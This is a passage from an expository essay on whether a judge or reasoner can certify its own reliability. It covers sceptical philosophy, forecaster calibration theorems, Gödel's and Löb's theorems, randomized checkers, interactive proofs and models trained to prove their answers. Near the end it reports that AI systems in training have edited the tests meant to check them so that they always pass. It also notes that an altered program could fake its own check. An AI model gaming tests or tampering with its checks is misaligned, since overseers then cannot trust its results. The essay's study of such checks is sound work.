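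Alston's argument avoids epistemic circularity because it concludes only that assuming sense perception is reliable is rational in practice. But Lammenranta points out that we use our senses and memory to discover which habits are established. He thinks Alston can therefore conclude only that if sense perception is reliable, it is practically rational to assume that it is, which is no better than the reliabilist's position. Lammenranta would give up the search for outside support and aim for a stable system of beliefs, like sailors rebuilding their ship while afloat. He admits that stability doesn't guarantee truth.

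This criticism is a little hard on Alston, because the question "what else could we do?" has force even without a survey of human customs. A more serious difficulty is that bad practices can be firmly established. Roman officials consulted animal entrails for centuries. One of Alston's two books defends beliefs based on religious experience, but the world's religions have well-established practices that lead to conflicting beliefs.

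The American philosopher Richard Foley thought that we should stop looking for a guarantee that our faculties are reliable. Even if Descartes had found a flawless argument that God exists and is no deceiver, we could still ask what ensures that an argument that seems flawless to us establishes the truth. We could ask the same about any higher standard of proof. In Foley's view, the most people can do is form opinions that meet their own standards after careful reflection, and trust their faculties while knowing that they might be badly wrong.

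Foley also argued that if we trust ourselves in this way, we should extend some trust to other people. Much of what we believe came from them, and their faculties are broadly like ours, so we can't consistently trust ourselves but no one else.

Foley acknowledges the risk, but his account is very permissive. Someone who carefully meets his own bizarre standards counts as rational in Foley's sense. Foley can answer that he never claimed rationality is a sign of truth.

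### Have they all conceded?

A sceptic will point out that nobody has produced a certificate of reliability. Machuca thinks that philosophers accept some circular arguments mainly because they are determined to avoid scepticism, and he compares this to waving a magic wand. He quotes Andrew Moon, who defends such arguments but admits he is uncomfortable using his memory to support the belief that his memory is reliable. Moon accepts the discomfort because he expects that living with scepticism would be worse. Machuca replies that if two positions are both objectionable, we can decline both instead of picking the less objectionable one.

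All these defenders of trust accept that a judge of last resort can't certify itself, but not the other premise the sceptic needs, that nobody should trust a judge without a certificate. That premise seems plausible because we ask for credentials in ordinary life, but we ask for them only where a good judge could have them. If no doctor could have a diploma, it would be silly to turn one away for not having it.

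The sceptic has a stronger argument in saying that a lack of evidence against a judge isn't evidence for it. If a missing certificate doesn't change the odds that a judge is reliable, then whether it is reasonable to trust the judge depends on what those odds were to begin with, and none of these philosophers has shown that they were good. Someone who trusts a judge by default assumes the odds are good until there is a reason to lower them.

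### Does the sceptic's argument refute itself?

Reid made fun of sceptics who use reasoning to overturn all reasoning, but the complaint is much older. Sextus Empiricus, who had argued at length that there is no such thing as proof, reports his opponents' reply in a passage that Sienkiewicz (2022) translates and analyses in *Proof against Proof*. They reply that if the sceptic merely asserts that there is no proof, they can assert the opposite with equal right, and if he proves it, there is at least one proof.

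Sienkiewicz points out a gap in this dilemma, since an argument might be persuasive without being a strict proof. Sextus himself later says that the arguments against proof are of this kind.

Modern versions of the charge concern justification. Richard Fumerton calls an argument epistemically self-refuting if the truth of its conclusion would leave us with no justification for accepting its premises. In Machuca's example, someone argues that natural selection favors survival and reproduction, that false beliefs can serve these ends as well as true ones, and that we therefore aren't justified in believing our faculties are reliable. But we learned about natural selection by using those faculties, so if the conclusion is true, we have lost our justification for the premises.

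This doesn't mean we can ignore the argument. Plantinga describes someone who accepts the premises and tries to ignore where they lead. She drops the conclusion because it has undermined her reasons for believing it. But then she trusts her faculties again, so the premises seem as good as before and lead her back to the same conclusion. After a few rounds, he says, we may be excused for setting the problem aside, as Hume did.

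Sceptics usually reply that they only borrow their premises from their opponents, who believe in reason, to find out where those beliefs lead. Mathematicians do something similar when they assume a claim in order to derive a contradiction from it. W. V. O. Quine agreed that a sceptic may assume science to refute it. Sextus compared his arguments to a ladder that a man kicks over once he has climbed it. Scholars disagree about whether he meant to accept that his arguments refute themselves. According to Sienkiewicz, Mark McPherran thinks he did and Luca Castagnoli thinks he didn't.

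Anyone who claims to have shown by argument that reason is unreliable undermines their own argument. The claim that no judge can certify itself doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't say that reason is unreliable. A person can argue for it with uncertified reasoning, as people do for everything else.

The defence succeeds too, but only against opponents who hold the beliefs the sceptic borrows, above all the belief that nobody should trust a judge without a certificate. Al-Ghazālī held something close to this during his crisis, as did Descartes at the start of the *Meditations*, but Buridan and Reid didn't. The belief is also awkward to hold, because if reason has no certificate, then by this rule we shouldn't trust any reasoning that led us to the rule. When a set of beliefs leads to an unacceptable conclusion, logic alone doesn't determine which one to give up, but this rule is a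 good candidate because it undermines our grounds for accepting it, which is a better reason to drop it than a dislike of scepticism.

A Pyrrhonist can say he never believed the rule either. He then has no argument that we ought to suspend judgement and can only report that he does. Machuca accepts this. He says he suspends judgement because that is how he reacts to the arguments, perhaps as a result of his philosophical training or evolutionary history, and that he can't say whether it is the correct response.

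### A judge under suspicion

All these defences of trust allow exceptions. On Alston's reading of Reid, we should accept a belief our faculties produce unless other beliefs they produce give us sufficient reason to reject it. Wright's entitlement lapses when there is sufficient reason to think the presupposition false. Under Goldman's second condition, a belief can lose its justification if a reliable check was available. Bergmann defends circular arguments only for people who neither seriously doubt the source nor ought to.

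Much then depends on when someone ought to doubt, but these philosophers give little guidance on that or on how a judge can regain lost trust.

Their best arguments are also much weaker once there is a specific reason for suspicion. Reid's complaint about arbitrary distrust doesn't apply to a witness who has taken a bribe, because the bribe is a reason to doubt him in particular. A missing certificate can count against a judge if a reliable judge could easily have obtained one. And we can't defend trusting a judge by saying we have no alternative if we could ask somebody else.

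The suspect judge may even be one's own mind. A pilot who is short of oxygen often feels well, and sometimes elated, while his judgement is failing. If a warning indicates that the cabin is losing pressure, his impression that he is thinking clearly is weak evidence that he is, because he might have the same impression even if his judgement were impaired. He would also be using that failing judgement to decide whether to believe the warning. Airlines therefore train pilots to put on their oxygen masks before they investigate, a rule made on the ground by people who were not short of oxygen.

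## What has been proved about forecasters and formal theories that vouch for themselves?

Statisticians have proved that a forecaster can be as confident and as wrong as the pilot short of oxygen, even if her reasoning is faultless. Logicians have proved that a mathematical theory with a reasonable amount of arithmetic in it can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Each of these theorems has its own conditions, and the logicians' theorems don't involve an adversary, so they aren't simply rigorous versions of the philosophers' argument.

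### A forecaster who is certain of being calibrated

A forecaster is calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often things happen. It should rain on about 30 per cent of the days to which she gives a 30 per cent chance of rain. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid asked what a coherent Bayesian would think of her own calibration. A Bayesian forecaster starts with a probability for every course the weather might take, and updates by Bayes' rule after each day's weather. She is coherent if no set of bets that she considers fair is sure to lose her money.

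We can check the forecaster on days picked by any rule that includes or excludes each day before anyone knows that day's weather. The rule might pick Sundays, days after rain, or days with a forecast near 30 per cent. Dawid proved that the forecaster is certain she will pass every such check in the long run. She gives probability 1 to the claim that, if the rule picks infinitely many days, the gap between her average forecast on those days and the share of them that are wet shrinks to zero.

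This is because she sees each forecast as a fair bet. If she gives rain a probability *f*, her error is 1 − *f* if it rains and −*f* if it doesn't, so the error she expects is

*f*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *f*)(−*f*) = 0.

The average result of a long series of small fair bets tends to zero, even if one day's result affects the next day's odds.

Dawid thought his theorem was bad news for the theory of coherence. Suppose each evening the forecaster names a temperature that she thinks tomorrow's high has an even chance of exceeding. After 100 days, the high has exceeded her number 80 times. By her own probabilities, the chance of 80 or more was less than one in a billion, so something seems to be wrong with her forecasts. But she had seen the earlier results when she chose her latest number and still thought the chances were even, so if she now raises her numbers, she departs from her own probabilities.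 Dawid concluded that a coherent forecaster must rule out that she is miscalibrated, however strong the evidence.

Dawid advised forecasters to be incoherent. He thought they should treat their own probabilities the way people treat a program for medical diagnosis, which they use while it seems to work and repair or replace when its predictions fail. He admitted that nothing guarantees that the repaired forecasts will be better.

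The statistician Joseph Kadane replied that no finite run of weather can contradict a claim about the infinite long run. He added that a forecaster who had considered every possible course of the weather would already have decided how to respond to the one that occurred, so she would have no reason to change anything now. But Kadane thought no human could consider every possibility. That is a good reason to take Dawid's advice, because a real forecaster who does badly may have discovered something she left out.

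Every coherent forecaster is certain that she is calibrated, so her certainty doesn't show that she is reliable. Kadane mentions a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent, so by Dawid's theorem he is certain that he is calibrated.

### Ten days against a rainmaker

Suppose a rainmaker controls the weather and wants to embarrass the forecaster. He makes it rain if she puts the chance of rain below 50 per cent, and keeps it dry otherwise.

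The forecaster thinks that the weather is like a series of tosses of one biased coin, and at the start she considers every bias equally likely. Dawid gives the forecast that follows from these beliefs:

chance of rain = (wet days so far + 1) / (days so far + 2).

| Day | Wet days so far | Forecast | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | dry |
| 2 | 0 | 33% | rain |
| 3 | 1 | 50% | dry |
| 4 | 1 | 40% | rain |
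| 5 | 2 | 50% | dry |
| 6 | 2 | 43% | rain |
| 7 | 3 | 50% | dry |
| 8 | 3 | 44% | rain |
| 9 | 4 | 50% | dry |
| 10 | 4 | 45% | rain |

We can sort her forecasts into two bands, those below 50 per cent and those of 50 per cent or more. In the upper band she forecast 50 per cent every time, and it never rained. In the lower band her forecasts averaged 41 per cent, and it always rained. She was wrong by at least 50 percentage points in both bands.

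On her assumptions, this alternation had a probability of 1 in 2,772, the same as any other order of five wet days and five dry ones. She forecasts 50 per cent for day 11. She is still certain that she will be calibrated in the long run, because Bayes' rule never lowers a probability of 1 in response to something she thought possible.

A cleverer forecaster would notice the alternation and forecast perhaps 10 per cent for day 11, and the rainmaker would then make it rain. Whatever her method, it rains on every day in the lower band and on no day in the upper one, so she is wrong by at least 50 points in any band she uses. The rainmaker doesn't need to hear the forecast if it comes from a fixed program that uses only past weather, because he can run the program himself.

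Oakes proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) that no coherent forecaster is calibrated for every possible sequence of weather. His proof imagines a rainmaker who lets chance decide whether it rains, but always gives rain a different probability from the one the forecaster announced.

How bad she looks depends on how we sort her forecasts. From day 10 onwards they all lie between 45 and 50 per cent, and it rains on half of those days. If we group all forecasts from 45 to 55 per cent together, she will eventually look excellent. But we could still see that her forecasts are poor by checking only the days after rain, because it never rains two days running.

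### Is it arrogant to be so certain?

Oakes showed that every forecaster fails on some weather. Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013), argued that such weather is typical. His proof uses a game in which two players take turns writing an endless record of the weather, each adding as many days as they like before handing over. The first player wants the forecaster to be calibrated in both bands, and the second wants her to fail.

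The second player can always win. On each turn she follows the rainmaker's rule until one of the bands is wrong by at least 25 points. If the record so far has 500 days in each band and is perfectly calibrated, she needs fewer than 1,000 more days. The first player can correct the errors on his next turn, but she can then make them large again, so they never converge to zero.

Mathematicians call a set meagre if the second player can always keep the finished record out of it, and they call the records outside it typical. In this sense, every forecaster fails on typical records, although every coherent Bayesian assigns probability zero to its own failure.

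Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, used results of this kind to accuse Bayesian reasoners of arrogance ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). Suppose someone sees an endless string of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the whole string is periodic, meaning that it repeats one block for ever. She is open-minded in the sense that, whatever she has seen, some further digits would make her think the string is probably periodic and others would make her think it probably isn't. Some strings will then make her keep changing her mind for ever. For example, a string might repeat 01 until she is convinced that it is periodic, become a jumble until she gives up the idea, then repeat everything so far until she is convinced again, and continue in this way. Belot proves that typical strings have this effect on her, even though at the start she gave all such strings together a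 probability of zero.

Belot objects that Bayesians aren't allowed to admit that they might fail at this task. He doesn't blame them for failing, since other open-minded methods also fail on typical strings. Someone estimating a coin's bias from repeated tosses has good reason to be confident, but a Bayesian has to be just as confident about the periodic string.

Adam Elga replied in 2016 that Belot's argument needs a rule called countable additivity. Under this rule, the probability that one of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Some Bayesians, including Bruno de Finetti, have not required it. Without it, a person can be sure that a change will come one day and still give probability zero to each particular day.

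*Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, 2018) uses a change of this kind to explain Elga's example. A coin lands heads either one time in ten or nine times in ten, and at some unknown point it switches to the other rate for good. At every stage the agent is certain that the switch is still to come, so if she has seen heads about one time in ten, she expects a long-run frequency of nine in ten. Elga argues that if the long-run frequency is really one in ten, she will become nearly certain of the wrong answer, and that she gave this some probability from the start. Cisewski and colleagues object that she isn't humble, because her certainty about the switch makes her practically certain at every stage that she is heading for the right answer.

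A later paper in the dispute, *Deceptive Credences* (2020), calls degrees of belief "deceptive" if they approach certainty in something false. Someone with deceptive degrees of belief can't tell whether they're becoming certain of a truth or a falsehood. The Academics made a similar claim about true and false impressions.

Cisewski and colleagues also criticise Belot's notion of "typical". If you toss a fair coin for ever, the share of heads will almost certainly settle at one half, but the set of records in which this happens is meagre. Someone who gave every meagre set probability zero would have to be certain that the share of heads will swing for ever between almost none and almost all, which is much odder than being certain of one's own calibration. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, reply that Belot never endorsed the conditions behind this criticism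 and that his argument has a more compelling version. Even if they are right about Belot, the coin example is a good reason not to read "typical" as "likely".

Cisewski and colleagues would rather judge modesty by whether people with rival opinions can come to agree by looking at the same evidence. They rely on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. It implies that if two Bayesians agree on which events have probability zero, both are practically certain that their opinions will merge as they share more evidence. This seems a sensible standard for a community of scientists, but it is a weak check on reliability, because the two ruled out the same events from the start and their later agreement can't show that they were right to do so.

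Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, accepts Belot's argument but thinks it applies only to people with precise probabilities. He represents an agent's opinions by a set of probability functions. She succeeds only if, from some point on, every function in the set gives the correct answer a probability above one half. Weatherson constructs a set that is open-minded about whether the string is periodic and assigns a probability of at least 50 per cent to its own failure.

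Weatherson admits that no rational person would hold these opinions, which work badly on simple data such as a 1 followed by thousands of 0s. The modesty also disappears once the string has opened with the same block twice and begun a third repetition, because the set then collapses into a single probability function, which again assigns probability 1 to success. But Weatherson only wanted to prove that a person can be open-minded and modest at once, and his example does that.

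This kind of modesty makes an agent more honest about her risks, but it doesn't certify her reliability either. Her estimate of a 50 per cent chance of failure comes from the same opinions as her forecasts, and a bad forecaster could give the same estimate.

### Hiding the forecast from the rainmaker

The rainmaker's rule works only if he knows the forecast when he chooses the weather. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who may choose her forecasts partly at random can be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather. In the usual version of the problem, described by Gupta and Ramdas (2022) in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, the adversary sees everything the forecaster does except her random choices. He can know her program and her whole history, but he must choose rain or no rain before he sees her latest random draw.

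One way to do this is a method that Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, call forecast-hedging. The forecaster picks today's forecast so that today's error will tend to cancel her past errors. Suppose she announces only multiples of 10 per cent. On the days when she said 40 per cent, there have been two more wet days than she forecast, and on the days when she said 50 per cent, there have been two fewer. Today she tosses a fair coin to choose between 40 and 50. Her total error now stands at four days, and it changes as follows:

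| Weather | She draws 40% | She draws 50% | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | +0.6 | −0.5 | +0.05 |
| Dry | −0.4 | +0.5 | +0.05 |

The average is the same in both rows, so the rainmaker gains nothing by choosing one kind of weather over the other. The remaining 0.05 comes from the gap between 40 and 50, and would be only 0.005 with steps of 1 per cent. If the two past errors differed in size, she would use a biased coin. She can always find two neighbouring forecasts like these, or a forecast with no error so far, because there can't have been too little rain on her 0 per cent days or too much on her 100 per cent days.

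Suppose the only change is that the rainmaker sees the coin before he acts. He makes it rain when the coin comes up 40 and keeps the day dry when it comes up 50, so the forecaster's error grows by at least 0.5 every day.

*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a different proof, which treats forecasting as a game in which the forecaster's loss is the rainmaker's gain. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a finite game of this type, if both sides can randomise, it makes no difference which side announces its plan first. If the rainmaker went first, the forecaster could work out the chance of rain from his plan and announce it, rounded a little, so she would be calibrated. She must therefore have a plan that works just as well when she goes first. However, this random plan protects her only if she can keep the outcome of each draw secret, as von Neumann's theorem allows.

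Foster and Hart show that a forecaster who never randomises can be calibrated even when the rainmaker hears her forecast first, provided we score her more leniently. Sharp bands treat 49.9 and 50 per cent as different forecasts. The more lenient score pools days with similar forecasts, using weights that change gradually. Foster and Hart think little is lost, since people who hear 49.9 per cent behave much like people who hear 50.

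A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the weather, because the hedging method uses no meteorology. Foster and Hart suggest calling the method "backcasting" rather than "forecasting", since it only keeps the past record calibrated. Foster and Vohra report a more general theorem by Alvaro Sandroni. It covers any test that ends after a finite number of days and that someone who knew the true probabilities would very probably pass. A forecaster who knows the test and can randomise can pass it with the same high probability, even if they know nothing about the weather.

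For this reason, Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating*, recommend testing expertise with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always says 50 per cent is calibrated and scores 0.25. A forecaster who gets each day exactly right is also calibrated but scores 0, the best possible score. The score is most useful for comparing forecasters, because 0.25 on its own might be a poor result or the best anyone could do, depending on how predictable the weather is.

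The randomising forecaster therefore has a guarantee against a clever opponent, but it covers only her calibration. It also requires that she have a secret source of randomness and learn each day's true weather. A rainmaker who could falsify the rain gauge could make her record look perfect while her forecasts were badly wrong.

### A theory that proves its own consistency

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. It proves every statement that can be derived this way, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel found a way to translate statements about proofs into statements about numbers. A theory of arithmetic can therefore express the statement that it is consistent, and we can ask whether it proves that statement.

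Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that it doesn't, if the theory is consistent, a computer could list its axioms, and it contains a modest amount of arithmetic. The theorem also requires a standard definition of "provable". Call the theory T, and write □P for the statement that T proves P. Then the definition must satisfy three conditions:

1. If T proves P, then T proves □P.
2. T proves that if □(P → Q) and □P, then □Q.
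3. T proves that if □P, then □□P.

Under the same conditions on the theory and on □, Martin Löb proved a broader theorem in 1955: if T proves □P → P, then T proves P. A consistent theory therefore can't prove □P → P for every statement P. For example, nobody knows whether every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A theory of arithmetic can prove that this conjecture is true if the theory proves it, but only if the theory does prove the conjecture.

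Löb's proof uses a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose T proves □P → P. Then the following argument works inside T.

1. If L is provable, then so is "if L is provable, then P".
2. If L is provable, then it is also provable that L is provable. Combining this with step 1, if L is provable, then P is provable.
3. By our supposition, P is true if it is provable. So if L is provable, then P.
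4. Step 3 is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
5. So L is provable, and by step 3, P.

Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's theorem if we take P to be "0 = 1". If T proved its own consistency, it would prove that "0 = 1" is not provable. It would therefore prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", because it would have proved the first half false. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

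A theory's proof of its own consistency would be no reason to trust the theory. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent. The grader that marked every sentence "correct" endorsed itself for the same reason. By Gödel's theorem, among theories that meet its conditions, only the inconsistent ones prove their own consistency, so such a proof would show that the theory is inconsistent.

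A theory that doesn't prove its own consistency is consistent, but this can't serve as a certificate, because nobody can search through infinitely many possible proofs to confirm that none of them proves the theory's consistency.

Consistency is also a much weaker property than reliability. If ordinary arithmetic is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem it can't refute the statement "ordinary arithmetic is inconsistent". Adding that statement as an axiom therefore produces another consistent theory, even though the new axiom is false.

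Mathematicians can prove a theory consistent by using methods the theory lacks. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen did this for arithmetic, using a form of induction that arithmetic can't prove. Someone who doubts arithmetic may also doubt this induction, but the proof at least doesn't use arithmetic alone to certify arithmetic. Some weak theories don't meet the conditions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and Dan Willard constructed some that prove their own consistency but can't prove that any two numbers have a product. These proofs give no added reassurance, because an inconsistent theory would also prove its own consistency.

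These theorems hold without an adversary, even for a theory that is true in every detail and whose axioms and proofs nobody has tampered with. They therefore resemble Sextus's argument about the criterion, which applies even to a perfect criterion, more than Descartes's argument about a deceiver.

### Trusting future opinions about mathematics

Löb's theorem concerns proof, which is all or nothing. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) showed that a reasoner that uses probabilities can trust itself to a considerable degree. The paper's algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as a separate theorem-prover slowly produces proofs.

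The probabilities work like prices in a market. A share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 70 per cent. The algorithm sets the prices so that no trader from a large class can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The class contains every trader whose orders change without sudden jumps as prices change and can be calculated in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

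The sentence "the price of this sentence on day *n* is below 50 cents" is the exact counterpart here of the rainmaker's rule. It is true if the price is below 50 cents and false otherwise. With one such sentence for each day, the prices approach 50 cents so closely that no trader in the class can exploit which side they fall on. Such prices are possible because sudden jumps are ruled out, as in Foster and Hart's lenient scoring.

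Garrabrant and colleagues also proved results about self-trust. Roughly, the algorithm's current probability for a statement, conditional on its later probability being above 70 per cent, is at least about 70 per cent. The algorithm also becomes nearly certain that its underlying theory has no proof of a contradiction shorter than some limit, even if the limit grows extremely fast from day to day. It doesn't become certain that the theory has no proof of a contradiction of any length. For ordinary arithmetic, the probability it gives to consistency settles strictly between 0 and 1.

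These guarantees hold only in the long run, with no deadline, and only against opponents who compute efficiently. A trader with unlimited computing time might exploit the prices forever. The algorithm also relies on the theorem-prover to supply correct proofs, and it is far too slow to be practical. Its trust in its own future opinions doesn't certify its reliability, since someone could write a bad program that reports the same trust. We believe this trust is well placed because of a proof that people can check without consulting the algorithm.

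### How much do the theorems help the sceptic?

Dawid's theorem supports the sceptic in one respect. It shows that, even without an adversary, a judge can reason perfectly and be certain of its own long-run success without having given us any evidence of that success.

Oakes's result is stronger than the philosophical argument in that the rainmaker actually makes the forecaster wrong, while the Academics' god only might be deceiving us. It is weaker in that the rainmaker can't hide the error. Anyone with an honest record of ten days' weather can see that something is badly wrong, including the forecaster, if she is willing to be incoherent. The philosophical argument needs an adversary who can make a faulty judge's record look exactly like a sound one's, and no theorem about calibration shows that one exists.

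Gödel's and Löb's theorems support only the claim about circularity in formal theories. Eyesight and memory have no list of axioms, so the theorems don't apply to them. The theorems also don't show that arithmetic is unreliable. Mathematicians have used it for centuries without finding a contradiction, which is decent evidence that it is consistent, though not a proof.

The positive results don't support the sceptic. Foster and Vohra's forecaster has a guarantee against an opponent who is trying to defeat it, because the opponent can't see the forecaster's random draw. Garrabrant's algorithm also has a guarantee against such an opponent, provided the opponent's computing time is limited. Limits like these also let a weak checker test a much more powerful judge.

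## Can a limited checker hold a more powerful judge to account?

A simple test can catch wrong answers from an adversary with unlimited computing power. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check one kind of calculation using coin tosses. Even such an adversary gets a wrong answer past twenty rounds of his test less than once in a million tries.

The calculation is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers. To get an entry in the product of two matrices A and B, you multiply a row of A by a column of B, number by number, and add up the results. For tables with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. Suppose somebody claims to have done this work, and hands over a table C with the claim that C = AB. The checker then

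1. tosses a coin for each of the 1,000 columns and writes down a column of numbers *r*, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails,
2. multiplies B by *r*, and then A by the result, to get A(B*r*),
3. multiplies C by *r*, and
4. rejects the claim if A(B*r*) and C*r* differ.

A true claim always passes. The checker only multiplies tables by single columns, so each round takes about three million multiplications instead of a billion.

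Here is a case small enough to do by hand, with a semicolon marking the start of a new row:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], AB = [19 22; 43 50].

A careless liar changes the 50 to 51. A more careful one changes the bottom row to 44 and 49, so the two errors cancel if the checker adds them. With two coins there are four possible results.

| Coins *r* | A(B*r*) | C*r*, careless liar | C*r*, careful liar |
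|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 19, 43 | 19, 43 | 19, **44** |
| 0, 1 | 22, 50 | 22, **51** | 22, **49** |
| 1, 1 | 41, 93 | 41, **94** | 41, 93 |

Both lies survive two of the four results, and no lie can survive more than half of the results, whatever the size of the tables. If C is wrong, it has at least one wrong entry. Changing the coin for that entry's column from 0 to 1, with all the other coins fixed, adds the true entry to one side of the comparison and the false entry to the other. The two sides therefore can't agree both before and after the change, so at least one of the coin's two results exposes the lie. A false claim survives one round with probability at most 1/2, and twenty rounds with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576.

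This argument doesn't depend on how the claimant chose C, so it holds however clever a liar is. By Bayes' rule, twenty passes multiply the odds that C is right by at least a million, even if an adversary chose every wrong answer. The adversary can't make a wrong answer pass as often as a right one. The self-tests in earlier sections failed because it could make a faulty judge pass as often as a sound one.

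The checker still has to trust a few things. She needs an exact statement of what counts as a right answer, here C = AB, and true copies of A and B. She relies on her own arithmetic. She also has to toss her coins after the claimant has committed to C, because a claimant who knew that both coins would land heads could submit the table with 44 and 49 and be sure to pass. The randomising forecaster had to hide her draws from the rainmaker for the same reason. Freivalds's test protects the checker against a claimant who is much better at mathematics than she is but can't predict or control her coin tosses. It doesn't answer Descartes, because his deceiver could corrupt everything she has to trust.

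A pass also certifies only the table C. The claimant may lie about the next one.

### Questioning a suspect program

In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan described checkers that, unlike Freivalds's, send the program further queries and use its outputs to test it.

One of their examples amounts to comparing railway maps. Each map shows numbered stations joined by lines, and the program has to say whether two maps show the same network with the stations numbered differently. No known method always does this quickly for large maps.

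Suppose the program reports that maps G and H show different networks. The checker secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the maps, renumbers its stations at random, and asks the program whether the result shows the same network as G. If G and H do differ, a sound program will answer yes exactly when the coin picked G. If they show the same network, the renumbered map gives no clue about which one it came from. Any program, however powerful, then has a one-in-two chance of answering correctly in each round, and less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing twenty rounds.

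If the program instead answers that the maps match, the checker uses more questions to work out which stations correspond. It attaches a marker to one station in G and an identical marker to a station in H, and asks whether the maps still match. It tries the stations of H in turn until the program answers yes, then moves on to the next station in G with a new marker. Once it has paired all the stations, it compares the two maps line by line, a test that every pairing fails if the networks differ.

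This kind of checker always passes a program that is right on every input, and almost never passes a wrong answer to the question being checked. If the program is right about these two maps but wrong about others, the checker may pass or reject the answer.

This is much closer to self-certification than anything Roxanne did with her fuel gauge, since the program supplies every verdict about networks. But her gauge was certain to match her notebook, whereas a program giving false verdicts has no way to determine which reply will pass the check. The checker contributes coin flips, some renumbering and a line-by-line comparison, which are much simpler than the program's job. Somebody still has to keep that small routine out of the program's reach, because an altered program that ran its own checker could simply print "passed".

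### A weak verifier and an unbounded prover

Blum and Kannan drew on an idea that other computer scientists had introduced in 1985, the interactive proof. In an interactive proof, a prover with no limit on its computing power tries to convince a verifier who has little time. The prover may know exactly how the verifier works, apart from her coin tosses. The procedure has to satisfy two conditions:

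- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, no prover can convince her, except with some small probability.

Soundness is a worst-case guarantee. It covers every false claim and every prover, including one that has spent a thousand years preparing.

Adi Shamir proved around 1990 that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation would take longer than the age of the universe. One such question is whether the player to move can win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. So a perfect player could convince you that a position is lost, even if you play badly and don't trust him.

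A second prover lets the verifier check even more, including computations exponentially longer than any she could run herself. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) compares the two provers to suspects trying to cover up a crime. She can check their answers against each other, as long as they can't confer. Roxanne's two fuel gauges were useful for a similar reason, and would have been useless if both had read the same float.

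These theorems assume that the verifier never makes a mistake, which is reasonable for a short program but not for a person. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore adds a second number to the guarantee, for how often the human carries out a check incorrectly. Suppose that a person running a test like Freivalds's makes a random mistake in 5 per cent of rounds, and that every mistake favours the wrong verdict. A false claim then survives twenty rounds only about once in 400,000 tries, but 64 per cent of true claims fail at least one round, so she will have to double-check her rejections. Predictable mistakes are more dangerous, because if she always reads a 7 as a 1, an adversary can choose false claims that she will miss every time.

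### A model that proves its answers

A student may know that a language model scores 90 per cent on algebra tests, but that doesn't tell him whether its answer to his question is right. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* to explain why they train models to act as provers, which give an answer and then have to convince a verifier that it is correct.

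Their experiments used a very small model and one task, finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. For 252 and 198 the answer is 18. The proof is a pair of whole numbers, here 4 and −5, such that

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

The verifier is an ordinary program that checks that 18 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the left-hand side, and therefore 18, so no common divisor can be larger than 18. If the model outputs 36, the first check fails because 36 doesn't divide 198. If it outputs 6, the second check fails for any pair of whole numbers, because every sum of whole-number multiples of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18. The verifier needs no randomness and never accepts a wrong answer.

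Amit and colleagues tested the trained models on 1,000 pairs of numbers that they had kept out of the training data.

| What the model trained on | Right answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for each proof the verifier accepted | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and some steps of the working | 98.6% | 96.0% |

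The working came from Euclid's method for finding common divisors, cut off after a fixed number of steps. The models also proved answers that would have needed more steps than they had seen in training, so they were not just copying those steps.

Learning to give proofs lowered the models' accuracy by about one percentage point, but a user of the last model can be sure of 96 answers in 100. Two or three of the other four are also right, though she can't tell which.

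These models prove one answer at a time to a verifier that somebody else wrote, so they don't certify themselves, despite the paper's title. Amit and colleagues call this verifier "the anchor of trust", and a person has to prove that it rejects wrong answers. A model can be unreliable on average and still never mislead a user who ignores every answer without a proof. Each skill also needed its own model and verifier.

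Many tasks have no such verifier, so people use a rough one. For example, programmers often treat code as correct if it passes a set of tests. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) mentions that AI systems in slightly misconfigured training environments have learned to edit the tests, which were supposed to be the trusted base, so that they always pass.

### Debate in place of a formula

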